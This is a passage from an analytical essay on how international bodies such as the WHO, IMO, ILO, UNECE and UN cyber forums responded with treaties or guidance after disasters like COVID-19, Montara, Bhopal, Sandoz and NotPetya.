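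The 2024 amendments created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required every country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations. Developing countries had wanted guaranteed access to medical products and a new fund. The amendments instead gave them a statement of principle on equity, a mechanism to coordinate existing sources of money, and a list of tasks for the WHO, such as assessing whether vaccines are available. Governments' duties to help with access depend on their national law and available resources. The amendments also set up a committee that can advise and encourage governments, although the United States and the European Union had wanted a body to check compliance.

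Eleven of the 196 states bound by the Regulations rejected the amendments. The sovereignty concerns that South Centre stressed are consistent with the rejections by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines rejected the amendments because their parliaments had not yet approved the new obligations. These seven states are expected to withdraw their rejections once their parliaments approve. The old 18-month limit would have given them until March 2026 to consult their parliaments, so the shorter deadline may have reduced participation, at least temporarily.

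Three more countries, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, had rejected the new timetable of 2022 but not the 2024 amendments. The old 24-month interval therefore applied to them, and the amendments' date of entry into force there was 19 September 2026. An opt-out procedure can allow a rule to take effect when governments disagree, but it can also leave neighbouring countries under different versions of the same regulations. For example, it is unclear what the Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency would mean for countries that rejected that new category.

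The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement decided in July 2022 to write a treaty under Article 19, though they left open the option of using regulations for parts of it. They missed their original deadline of May 2024, and the Assembly gave them another year. In committee, 124 countries voted for the text, none against, and 11 abstained. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025.

The wider round of amendments took two years to negotiate and the treaty almost three and a half. The treaty covered more subjects and placed more of the obligations on governments themselves. Legal procedure does not obviously explain the difference in time, since members had to agree on a text in both cases. Procedure had a clear effect after adoption. No government had to ratify the amendments, and they entered into force in less than 16 months, while the treaty was still not binding on any government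 after 18 months.

### The annex on pathogens and vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement includes a bargain called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

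The WHO's members left the details, including who counts as a participating manufacturer and what a company must sign, to an annex. They already had a model in a smaller system, run since 2011, that covered only influenza and did not bind governments. They created it after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because the country expected to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines.

Genetic sequences make the problem harder. A company can design a vaccine from a published sequence without receiving a sample, as Moderna did for COVID-19 in January 2020. If a country puts the sequence of a new virus in an open database, a manufacturer abroad can use it and owe nothing in return. Requiring a contract first preserves the country's bargaining power, but researchers may have to wait.

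The African countries in the talks have proposed a "federated model" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Countries or regional centres would keep samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to accept terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the view that manufacturers may be able to get sequences anyway, but said this was no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules. At the September 2026 round, developing countries united in support of binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Days earlier, the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had warned that ideological polarisation over access to pathogens threatened to derail the whole agreement.

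Negotiators were due to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but ran out of time, so members extended the talks by up to a year. In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests.

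The ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that further rounds are planned for January, February and March 2027. The agreement opens for signature only once the Assembly has adopted the annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional organization for the Americas. It therefore had no signatures or ratifications in late 2026. It needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, so even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the treaty is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

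Leaving the annex for later resembles the 1986 compromise on nuclear weapons, except that the WHO's members agreed their treaty could not enter into force until they had resolved the postponed dispute. Developing countries had good reason to insist on this condition, since the treaty would have given them few of the benefits they had negotiated for without the annex.

### When a major power leaves

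President Trump announced on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO. Six months later his administration rejected the 2024 amendments, which came from a process the Biden administration had helped start. On 22 January 2026 the government declared the withdrawal complete. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states' political influence.

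The WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. It has not paid. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) argues that payment is a legal condition of withdrawal and that the United States is therefore still a member. It put the debt at $133 million or more in early 2026, while Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026) gives about $280 million. In May 2026 an Assembly committee agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues remain unpaid, which only makes sense if the country is still a member. The WHO also continued to count seven Soviet-bloc countries as members after they tried to leave in 1949 and 1950,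 listing them as inactive and later letting them return after paying a fraction of their debts.

The American rejection did not delay the amendments for other countries. Unlike the SOLAS procedure, which gives extra weight to states with large fleets, the WHO's rules take no account of a country's wealth, population or drug industry. The amendments could therefore easily enter into force without the United States, even though its laboratories, data and manufacturers are very important in a pandemic.

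A state that rejects an amendment is still bound by the earlier rules. New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper, reports that this is the case for the 11 states that rejected the 2024 changes to the Regulations. If the United States is still a WHO member, it therefore still has to report possible international emergencies within 24 hours. If its withdrawal is valid, that obligation is at least in doubt, because the country took it on as a member. Either way, the WHO cannot force a government to report. It can look for unofficial information about an American outbreak, but without official cooperation it may learn less, and later.

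An opt-out also doesn't replace the money the WHO loses when a member leaves. The American departure led the WHO to cut its base budget by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, and to lay off nearly a quarter of its staff, according to Health Policy Watch. Much of what a standing organization is supposed to supply after a disaster is staff to prepare drafts and organize meetings.

Some American companies could take part in the benefit-sharing annex even if their government stays out of the treaty, because the contracts would be between manufacturers and the WHO. A company might sign to get early access to pathogens. But in a severe pandemic the American government could still restrict vaccine exports, and it would have made no promise under the treaty to allow them.

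### Did the WHO make agreement possible or limit it?

| Disaster | Rule | Draft before the disaster | Adopted | In force | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, from November 2002 | 2005 Regulations | Yes, a revision under way since 1995 | May 2005 | June 2007 | Yes |
| COVID-19, emergency declared January 2020 | New timetable for amendments | None known | May 2022 | May 2024 | Yes, except for four states that rejected it |
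| COVID-19 | 2024 amendments | None known | June 2024 | September 2025 | Yes, except for 11 states that rejected them |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement | None known | May 2025 | Not yet | Not until 60 states ratify |

COVID-19 killed millions of people and reached every region of the world, yet WHO members took more than four years to adopt substantial new rules, about twice as long as after SARS. They took longer in part because they had no draft to start from and because the negotiations were broader, covering who gets scarce vaccines as well as who must report an outbreak.

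The WHO nevertheless gave governments a forum in which to keep negotiating after they missed their deadlines. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026), a statement by a group that had reviewed the response to COVID-19 at the Assembly's request, points out that members worked until the last hour to reach agreement in both 2024 and 2025. After the failure of May 2024, the Assembly extended the talks and the same working group carried on, so nobody had to call a new conference or decide whom to invite. Members completed the treaty even though the United States did not take part in the final negotiations. Kavanagh, a health policy scholar quoted in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, suggested that its absence might have had an upside.

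The opposite argument is that working through the WHO weakened the results. Its members include nearly every state, and they prefer to decide by consensus, so any determined group can hold out for changes. Such groups got the compliance body and the new fund removed from the amendments. A smaller group of willing countries might have agreed on stronger rules, as eight European governments did for ferries in Stockholm. That approach suits pandemics less well, because viruses, unlike ferries, don't travel on scheduled routes. An agreement among vaccine producers alone would also have left out many of the countries where new pathogens are likely to appear.

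The WHO's formal rules do not require consensus. Under Article 19, if everyone voted, 130 of its 194 members could adopt the annex over the objections of the rest, and developing countries could come close to that number by themselves. They have not tried to force a vote, probably because winning one would achieve little. The losing governments, including several whose companies make the vaccines, could refuse to ratify.

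## Oil rigs and chemical plants: accidents outside any world body's mandate

Shipping, nuclear power, aviation and health each had a world organization whose mandate covered the disaster at least in part, but offshore drilling and chemical plants did not. The IMO dealt with ships, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, dealt with workers' safety. Neither had a clear mandate to protect people in one country from an accident at an oil well or a pesticide warehouse in another.

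### How the IMO took on oil pollution

The IMO's founding treaty of 1948 covered safety and efficient navigation but did not mention pollution. By the 1960s the organization was also responsible for a 1954 treaty on the deliberate discharge of oil, but no international rules settled who should pay after a tanker accident. On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England carrying 117,000 tonnes of crude oil. Rares calls it the world's first major oil tanker disaster in *Ships that changed the law*.

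Rosalie Balkin, a former head of the IMO's legal division, described the victims' position in a speech published in Maura's *Special Session to Commemorate the 1971 Fund* (2015). In most countries, claimants had to show that the accident had caused their loss, identify who was responsible and prove that this person was at fault. After a spill on the high seas, they might fail at any of these steps or be unable to bring the defendant before a national court.

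At Britain's request, the organization's Council set up an ad hoc legal group, which became the IMO's Legal Committee. The group drew on a study from the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers. On 29 November 1969, 32 months after the grounding, governments adopted two conventions. One allows a coastal state to act on the high seas against a damaged ship that threatens its shores with oil. The other, the Civil Liability Convention, makes tanker owners pay for pollution damage. Both entered into force in 1975.

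Under the Civil Liability Convention, victims do not have to prove fault. The shipowner is liable up to a limit and must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Another convention, in 1971, created a fund, financed by companies that receive oil, to cover damage above the owner's limit. Suppose a spill causes $50 million of damage and the owner's limit is $20 million. The insurer pays the first $20 million and the fund pays the other $30 million, provided the total stays below the fund's own limit.

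Governments did all this before they updated the IMO's founding treaty. Amendments adopted in 1975 (IMCO 1975) added the control of "marine pollution from ships" and related legal matters to the organization's purposes, and made the Legal Committee a permanent organ. They took effect in May 1982, 15 years after the Torrey Canyon ran aground. When most members wanted a problem solved, they had acted even though the founding treaty did not mention it.

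### The Montara blowout and Indonesia's proposal

On 21 August 2009 a well blew out at the Montara platform in the Timor Sea, in waters where Australia controls drilling. The operator, the Australian subsidiary of a Thai oil company, needed more than ten weeks to stop the leak. Taufan (2019) puts the flow at about 400 barrels a day, which would make some 30,000 barrels in all, though other estimates are much higher.

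Indonesia described the effects a year later in *Proposal to add a new work programme item* (2010), a paper to IMO's Legal Committee. By 30 August, oil slicks and sheen covered 1,750 square miles. Within days they covered 5,800 square miles and had entered Indonesian waters, where weathered oil was found 38 miles from the island of Rote. The Indonesian government concluded from laboratory tests that oil from the well had damaged its marine environment. Fishermen's catches around Kupang fell sharply, and seaweed farmers on the affected coast harvested less between September 2009 and January 2010.

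While Indonesia was preparing its case, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 crew members and led to a leak of 4 million barrels of oil, according to the Comité Maritime International (2018), which adds that no convention in force covered liability for either spill. Governments around the North Sea had written a convention in the 1970s that required insurance and imposed liability without fault, but it never entered into force. Oil companies working there set up a voluntary compensation scheme instead.

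Indonesia proposed a global treaty based closely on the rules for tankers:

- The owner or operator of an offshore installation would be liable for pollution damage, whether or not it was at fault.
- It would have to carry insurance, and a certificate to prove it.
- Victims could claim directly from the insurer.
- They could claim only against the owner or operator, so that they would not have to work out which of several contractors had made the mistake.
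- Some form of burden-sharing, possibly a supplementary fund, would spread the cost.

The paper argued that a company as large as BP, which was responsible for the Deepwater Horizon well, could perhaps pay for all the damage, but that a smaller one might not be able to. Indonesia expected the committee to need three sessions, and wanted the treaty finished by 2013 and in force by 2015.

### The objection that rigs are not ships

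At the committee's meeting in November 2010, most delegations that spoke supported working on the subject. Some doubted whether it was within the IMO's mandate, and the relevant passage of the organization's strategic plan referred only to shipping. The committee recommended adding offshore oil activities to that passage. The IMO's Council, which supervises the committees, did not approve the change and asked the committee to look at the question again.

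By the time it did, in April 2012, Brazil had submitted a written objection. IMO's *Report of the Legal Committee on the Work of Its Ninety-Ninth Session* (2012) summarizes the arguments. Brazil maintained that under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the IMO could deal with offshore platforms only as far as they affected navigation. The IMO's founding treaty confined its work on pollution to pollution from ships. Members had added this wording in 1975 to broaden the mandate. Brazil also argued that shipping routinely involves many countries while drilling rarely affects a second one, so neighbours should settle the matter in bilateral or regional agreements.

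Indonesia replied that the law of the sea also obliges states to prevent pollution from installations under their control and to ensure that victims can get prompt and adequate compensation. Its supporters pointed out that the IMO had dealt with piracy and maritime security, which its founding treaty does not mention, and had already made binding rules about platforms. A 1988 protocol covers violent attacks on platforms. The IMO's main pollution treaty limits the oil in their routine discharges, and another treaty requires their operators to have emergency plans and report spills. These rules did not cover who would pay for the damage from a leaking platform.

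Other delegations had practical objections. Some feared that a treaty would interfere with a state's right to control drilling in its own waters. Another argument was that rigs did not need an international liability regime when they had no international safety regime, whereas tankers had both. The drilling contractors' association worried that the new wording in the strategic plan could lead the IMO to regulate how companies design and operate rigs.

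A delegation suggested asking the UN's law of the sea office whether the issue fell within the IMO's mandate. The IMO's legal director answered that only member states could decide that. The Secretary-General suggested developing guidance without settling the question or changing the strategic plan. The committee agreed, and recorded that there was "no compelling need" for an international convention.

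Indonesia said in 2013 that it still preferred a binding treaty but would work on guidance. Some delegations saw no need for IMO guidance, and one view was that writing it might delay the regional agreements it was meant to encourage. Denmark joined Indonesia in leading the work, and 33 countries attended a meeting on the draft in April 2015, according to Fonseca (2015), in *Transboundary Oil Pollution Debated in IMO*. The committee "noted" the finished text in April 2017, more than seven and a half years after the blowout, and encouraged governments to consider it when negotiating with their neighbours, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 104th session, 26-28 April 2017* (2017).

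### How much the mandate mattered

The dispute about the mandate delayed Indonesia's proposal and gave its opponents a second chance to stop it. In 2010 most of those who spoke supported the proposal in principle. The committee could have started work at once if the strategic plan had already mentioned rigs. Instead, the question went to the Council and came back 17 months later, when the opposition was better organized. In 2013 a delegation argued that the committee could not draft a binding text, because the subject was not in the IMO's plan of work.

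An earlier treaty suggests that a country's persistence can succeed when nobody disputes the mandate. Balkin recalls that IMO members initially showed little interest in a convention on spills of ships' own fuel, and that negotiations continued largely because Australia insisted. Governments adopted the convention in 2001, and it entered into force in 2008. Indonesia was just as persistent, holding two international conferences in Bali and running a working group between sessions. But it was asking the committee to extend its work beyond ships.

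However, the opponents' interests probably mattered more than the legal text. Bellona's *Arctic shipping expands as Chinese and Korean transit ambitions collide* (2012) lists Britain, Norway, the United States and Canada among the countries that blocked the change to the strategic plan. All four have offshore oil industries, as does Brazil. If the mandate had been their only concern, they could have supported changing the strategic plan or holding a treaty conference outside the IMO. Several delegations instead argued that no global treaty was needed in any forum. Only seven IMO member states took part in Indonesia's first Bali conference in 2011, so an ad hoc treaty does not seem to have had enough support either.

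In May 2013 the United States, Canada, Norway and the five other Arctic states signed a binding agreement to help each other respond to oil spills. They negotiated it through the Arctic Council, which cannot make binding rules itself. Three of the governments that Bellona lists could therefore accept new obligations on oil pollution without a standing organization to adopt them. The agreement covered equipment, warnings and cooperation, and did not make oil companies liable for damage in other countries.

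A clear mandate would not have guaranteed a working treaty. The IMO's members adopted a convention in 1996 on liability for chemicals and other hazardous cargoes carried by sea, and revised it in 2010 because governments were not ratifying it. In April 2017, at the session where it noted the guidance on rigs, the IMO reported that Norway had recently become the first country to join the revised version, which needed at least 12 countries to take effect.

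### Compensation without a treaty

Without a convention, Indonesian seaweed farmers had to sue the Montara operator in Australia. They faced much the same difficulties as tanker victims had in 1967. The company admitted operating the well negligently but denied owing the farmers a duty of care and argued that nobody had proved its oil had reached their coast. Experts gave evidence on currents, satellite images and how oil changes as it drifts.

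In March 2021, more than 11 years after the blowout, the Federal Court of Australia (2021) found that the oil had reached parts of the Rote and Kupang region and destroyed the crop of Daniel Sanda, the farmer who brought the case. It assessed his loss at about 253 million rupiah. The company appealed, then agreed to pay A$192.5 million to settle the claims of more than 15,000 farmers. The court approved the settlement in February 2023 (*Sanda v PTTEP Australasia (Ashmore Cartier) Pty Ltd (Settlement Approval)*, 2023). The sum comes to less than A$13,000 a farmer, before deductions for legal costs and a commission of up to 30 percent for the firm that financed the lawsuit.

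The settlement did not cover Indonesia's own claim for damage to the sea. In November 2022 the government was still planning to seek $1.75 billion, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt to seek $1.75b for environmental damage over Montara oil spill* (2022). After Deepwater Horizon, US federal law required BP to pay for cleanup and restoration, and the company paid billions to states, communities and others, according to SkyTruth's *Environmental justice victory* (2021). Indonesia could not pass such a law for a well in Australian waters.

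Australia and Indonesia tried bilateral agreements, the approach Brazil had recommended. Australia informed Indonesia about Montara under a 1996 memorandum on oil spills, but the memorandum gave the farmers no way to obtain compensation. Taufan lists another memorandum, from 2018, on transboundary oil pollution.

### Bhopal

The deadliest industrial accident in history began on the night of 2 December 1984, when about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Thousands of people died within days, many in the poor neighbourhoods next to the plant. Estimates that include later deaths from illness exceed 15,000.

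The physical harm was confined to India, but responsibility extended to an American company, Union Carbide, which owned just over half of the business that ran the plant. Victims sued Union Carbide in New York, where a judge ruled in 1986 that Indian courts should hear the case. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

Governments responded mainly through national law. India passed a general environmental protection act in 1986, and in the same year the United States began requiring companies to tell local communities about the hazardous chemicals they held. The first international responses were voluntary. Canadian chemical companies launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1985, and their American counterparts adopted it in 1988. That year the United Nations Environment Programme started APELL, a scheme to help companies, local officials and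 residents plan for emergencies together. It addressed a failing at Bhopal, where people living near the plant did not know what the gas was or how to protect themselves.

The ILO produced the first worldwide treaty on the subject. It had no general authority over the chemical industry, but its mandate covers accidents that kill workers, and its yearly conference can adopt conventions by a two-thirds vote. It published a code of practice on major industrial accidents in 1991. On 22 June 1993, eight and a half years after Bhopal, it adopted the *Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents Convention*, usually called Convention 174.

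Convention 174 protects the public as well as employees. Employers must identify installations that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, assess the risks, report to the authorities and prepare emergency plans. Governments must have a policy for keeping new hazardous plants apart from homes, and must make sure that people nearby know what to do in an accident. Workers can interrupt an operation if they reasonably believe that a major accident is imminent. An exporting state that has banned a substance or process at home because it could cause a major accident must make information about the ban available to importing countries.

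The convention needed two ratifications to take effect. Armenia's, in January 1996, was the second, and the convention came into force a year later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents* shows how slowly others followed. Brazil ratified in 2001 and India in June 2008, more than 23 years after Bhopal. About 20 of the ILO's 187 members have now joined, but the United States is not among them.

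The ILO's role complicates the idea that chemical safety suffered from the lack of a world body. From 1984 there was a standing organization with a partial mandate, a secretariat and a regular conference that could write binding rules. The ILO eventually wrote a demanding convention, which most governments have ignored. A specialized chemical safety organization might have produced a more detailed technical text sooner, but it is much less clear that it could have persuaded governments to ratify it.

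### The Sandoz fire and the Rhine

On 1 November 1986, a fire broke out near Basel in a warehouse where the Swiss chemical company Sandoz stored more than 1,000 tonnes of chemicals, mainly pesticides. Nobody died in the fire, but water from the firefighters' hoses washed many tonnes of the chemicals into the Rhine, which turned red. The pollution killed fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream, including almost all the eels, and waterworks in Germany and the Netherlands stopped drawing from the river.

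The countries along the Rhine had already created an international commission in 1950 to deal with pollution, and a 1976 treaty on chemicals in the river required governments to warn each other of any accident that could seriously threaten the water. But Swiss authorities were slow to raise the alarm. As with the safety rules at Fukushima, the main international obligation already existed, but officials had not carried it out properly.

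Ministers from the Rhine countries met less than two weeks after the fire. In October 1987, 11 months after it, they adopted the Rhine Action Programme, which the commission had prepared. They agreed to halve discharges of the worst pollutants by 1995, make plants along the river safer and bring salmon back by 2000. The programme was not legally binding, but discharges of most of the listed pollutants fell by at least half, and salmon returned to the river in the 1990s. The governments had common targets, a commission that published measurements, and voters who could see the river's condition. A binding treaty that took years to ratify might have achieved less.

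The European Community responded by amending its 1982 directive on major industrial accidents, named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. Member states tightened the directive in March 1987, after Bhopal, and again in November 1988, when they extended stricter rules to the storage of dangerous substances. The Sandoz fire two years earlier had happened at a storage site, but in Switzerland, which was not a member and so was not bound by the directive.

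A wider treaty came from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body whose members also include the United States and Canada. Governments adopted its Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents in Helsinki on 17 March 1992, more than five years after the fire. It entered into force on 19 April 2000 and has just over 40 parties, including the European Union. The United States and Canada signed it but have not ratified it.

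The convention requires a government to identify plants on its territory that could cause serious harm across a border, and to tell the neighbouring countries about them. The governments should then agree on which plants the treaty covers, make their emergency plans compatible and give the public on both sides a chance to comment. If an accident happens, the country must warn its neighbours without delay. The treaty excludes nuclear accidents, military sites and accidents at sea, including drilling accidents, so it would not apply to a spill like Montara's even in Europe.

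### Whether borders explain the difference

| Disaster | Result | Draft before the disaster | Adopted | In force | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon, March 1967 | Intervention and Civil Liability Conventions | None known | November 1969 | 1975 | Yes |
| Montara, August 2009 | IMO guidance on liability for offshore spills | A North Sea treaty of the 1970s, never in force | Noted April 2017 | Not applicable | No |
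| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | No separate proposal; cited in support of Indonesia's | As for Montara | None | Not applicable | No |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | ILO Convention 174 | None known | June 1993 | January 1997 | Yes, for about 20 states |
| Sandoz, November 1986 | Rhine Action Programme | None known | October 1987 | Not applicable | No |
| Sandoz, November 1986 | Extension of the Seveso directive | Yes, the directive of 1982 | November 1988 | Deadline of June 1990 | Yes, for European Community members |
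| Sandoz, November 1986 | UNECE industrial accidents convention | None known | March 1992 | April 2000 | Yes, for just over 40 parties |

The response to Bhopal may have been weak because the gas did not cross a border, in which case the lack of a world body made little difference. Bhopal and Sandoz fit this explanation well. Bhopal killed thousands of people in one country and led to voluntary programmes and a treaty that few states joined. After the Sandoz accident killed fish in several countries, ministers met within two weeks, and the regional treaty that resulted has about twice as many parties.

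But the two accidents differed in other ways. The Rhine countries had a commission, all belonged to UNECE, and most belonged to the European Community, whereas India and its neighbours had no comparable regional bodies. The Sandoz fire also came six months after Chernobyl, when Europeans were already alarmed about disasters spreading from other countries. Because Sandoz involved both cross-border harm and organizations able to respond, and Bhopal had less of both, comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

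The UNECE convention is better evidence that borders matter. Its duties apply only to plants that could harm another country. If a factory deep inside a large European state released a gas as deadly as Bhopal's, and the gas stayed within that state, the convention would not apply. Governments had an organization and were writing a treaty on industrial accidents, but they still limited it to harm they might suffer from abroad.

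Montara and Deepwater Horizon are a closer match, since they happened eight months apart and the same IMO committee discussed both. Indonesia, which had suffered from a well it could not regulate, asked for a liability treaty after Montara. Deepwater Horizon released more than a hundred times as much oil, going by Taufan's estimate for Montara, but the United States did not ask for a treaty because its own law already allowed it to make BP pay. The amount of damage therefore did not determine the response, but cross-border harm explains quite well which government wanted an international rule.

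The Torrey Canyon and Montara spills both polluted waters that the victims' government could protect only with other countries' cooperation, and both sets of victims struggled to obtain compensation. Governments adopted a liability treaty within 32 months of the Torrey Canyon spill, but Indonesia failed to get one after Montara. The missing mandate partly explains the difference, although members had overcome a similar gap in 1967. How the risk is distributed probably matters more. Almost any coastal state can suffer a spill from a passing tanker, so most governments could imagine themselves as the victim. A rig stays in one place, usually far from any border, and a government with a large offshore industry is more likely to have to pay compensation than to receive it. The National University of Singapore's *International Legal Framework* (2026) makes a similar distinction between ships,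 which can pollute in all maritime zones, and offshore activities, which take place mainly in waters under one coastal state's jurisdiction.

Compensation is also unusually hard to settle by treaty. *In the aftermath of the disaster* (Faure, 2016) finds that international environmental law offers relatively few ways to compensate victims, and that these focus on nuclear accidents and marine pollution. UNECE members tried to add chemical accidents after January 2000, when a dam failed at a gold-processing plant in Romania and cyanide flowed down the Tisza into Hungary, killing huge numbers of fish. The harm had crossed a border, and this time UNECE had a mandate and two related conventions to build on. In May 2003 governments adopted a protocol that would make the operators of such plants liable for damage in other countries. It needs 16 ratifications to enter into force and has only one,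 from Hungary.

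## Cyberattacks: NotPetya and the absence of a responsible body

On 27 June 2017, malicious software later named NotPetya began spreading from Ukraine through company networks around the world. It was a deliberate attack, which the British and American governments later attributed to the Russian military. No international organization was responsible for investigating it or proposing rules afterwards.

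The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, and ports closed in several parts of the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers (Fortune, 2018). The attack also hit the food company Mondelez and government computers in several countries, and disrupted production and deliveries at the consumer goods maker Reckitt Benckiser for up to two months. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. The security firm ESET said 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, but that figure probably reflects the number of infected computers better than the financial losses, since multinational companies reported the largest losses. NotPetya was a severe economic disaster, but it is not comparable to Bhopal or the Estonia because nobody is known to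 have died as a direct result.

Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility. The White House promised "international consequences" but would not specify them, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The United States imposed sanctions the following month. In October 2020 it charged six Russians it linked to Russian intelligence, as Security Management's *U.S. Charges Russian Hackers in Most Destructive Cyberattack in History* describes. Neither government proposed a treaty in response.

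### Nineteen years of talks before the attack

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on information security in 1998. From 2003 it set up a series of temporary expert groups, each with members from a limited number of states (Mráz and Filipová, 2026, *Regular Institutional Dialogue*). The 2013 group agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 group, which included a Russian expert, recommended 11 voluntary norms. According to the American foreign policy institute CFR, these say that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack each other's computer emergency teams, and should help other countries investigate attacks. If Britain and the United States are right that the Russian military was behind NotPetya, it ignored those norms within two years.

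Another group then tried to agree on how international law applies, but it ended without consensus on 23 June 2017, four days before NotPetya. The dispute was about one paragraph of the group's draft report, according to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. The paragraph dealt with self-defence, the law of armed conflict, and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Cuba and, reportedly, Russia and China rejected the text, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized*.

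In *Explanation of Position*, the American expert Markoff (2017) accused the governments that refused to affirm these rules of believing they could act in cyberspace without limits. Cuba objected, and repeated in 2026, that treating a cyberattack like a military attack would allow states to answer it with force. That worry is reasonable when a victim can't be sure who attacked it, but leaving the rules on retaliation unclear doesn't stop governments from retaliating.

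When NotPetya struck, the UN therefore had no group working on the subject. The General Assembly did not create new ones until December 2018, when it set up two because governments disagreed about the format. It approved another small expert group by 138 votes to 12 and a working group open to every member by 119 votes to 46. Both finished in 2021 with consensus reports that kept the 11 norms voluntary. A second open working group ran from 2021 to 2025.

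### A permanent forum that decides by consensus

In July 2025 the working group agreed to create a permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism. In *Global Cyber Security*, Meyer (2026) calls this a major outcome of four years of effort. The mechanism is open to all UN members, meets every year and uses the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as its secretariat, so it has the basic features of a standing organization.

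However, the mechanism can't make binding rules. Under its UN terms, it is a subsidiary of the General Assembly and may "consider" additional legal obligations. At most, it could recommend a treaty, which governments would then have to adopt and ratify. It also takes all its decisions by consensus, so any one of the UN's 193 members can block even a recommendation. By comparison, 97 countries must object to block an amendment to an ICAO annex.

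The mechanism's first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. At the first full session in July, members adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027. Australia and Egypt will lead a group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead a group on helping countries protect their critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, scheduled both groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

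Any government can exclude an outside organization from the UN's cybersecurity talks without giving a reason, and governments blocked 50 of the 92 that applied, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Losing outside experts is a serious handicap because private companies run most of the networks and hold much of the evidence about attacks. In 1986 the IAEA could draw on its own nuclear specialists, whereas the UN's disarmament office supports diplomacy and does not investigate cyberattacks.

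The July session also showed how far apart governments remain on a treaty. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela wanted new binding rules. France considered them secondary, and South Korea and Israel thought existing law was enough. Ukraine, where NotPetya began, also opposed new binding rules and asked for states to be held accountable under existing law. That afternoon, Algeria supported a treaty, while the United States said it would not accept any language suggesting a need for new obligations and called the proposed discussion "a stalking horse for treaty-making".

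Many smaller states want to wait. Kiribati sent a delegation of three, one of whom would have to write its national position on international law while doing several other jobs. Its delegate said that negotiating the Cybercrime Convention for three years had used almost all of the delegation's resources and left the country's networks no better defended. Only 37 states have published their own positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026). Counting the states covered by the joint positions of the African Union and the European Union brings the total to more than 100.

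### The Cybercrime Convention

Governments did write a binding global treaty on cybercrime during these years. In December 2019 the General Assembly approved a Russian proposal to draft the convention, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. An ad hoc committee wrote the text, with staff from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and governments began signing it in October 2025. Russia counted 78 signatories in July 2026. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

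The convention requires each party to make certain acts crimes under its own law, including breaking into computer systems, damaging data and committing fraud online. Parties must also help each other preserve and share electronic evidence and extradite suspects. The convention does not prohibit one state from attacking another, specify how the victim may respond, or provide for compensation between states.

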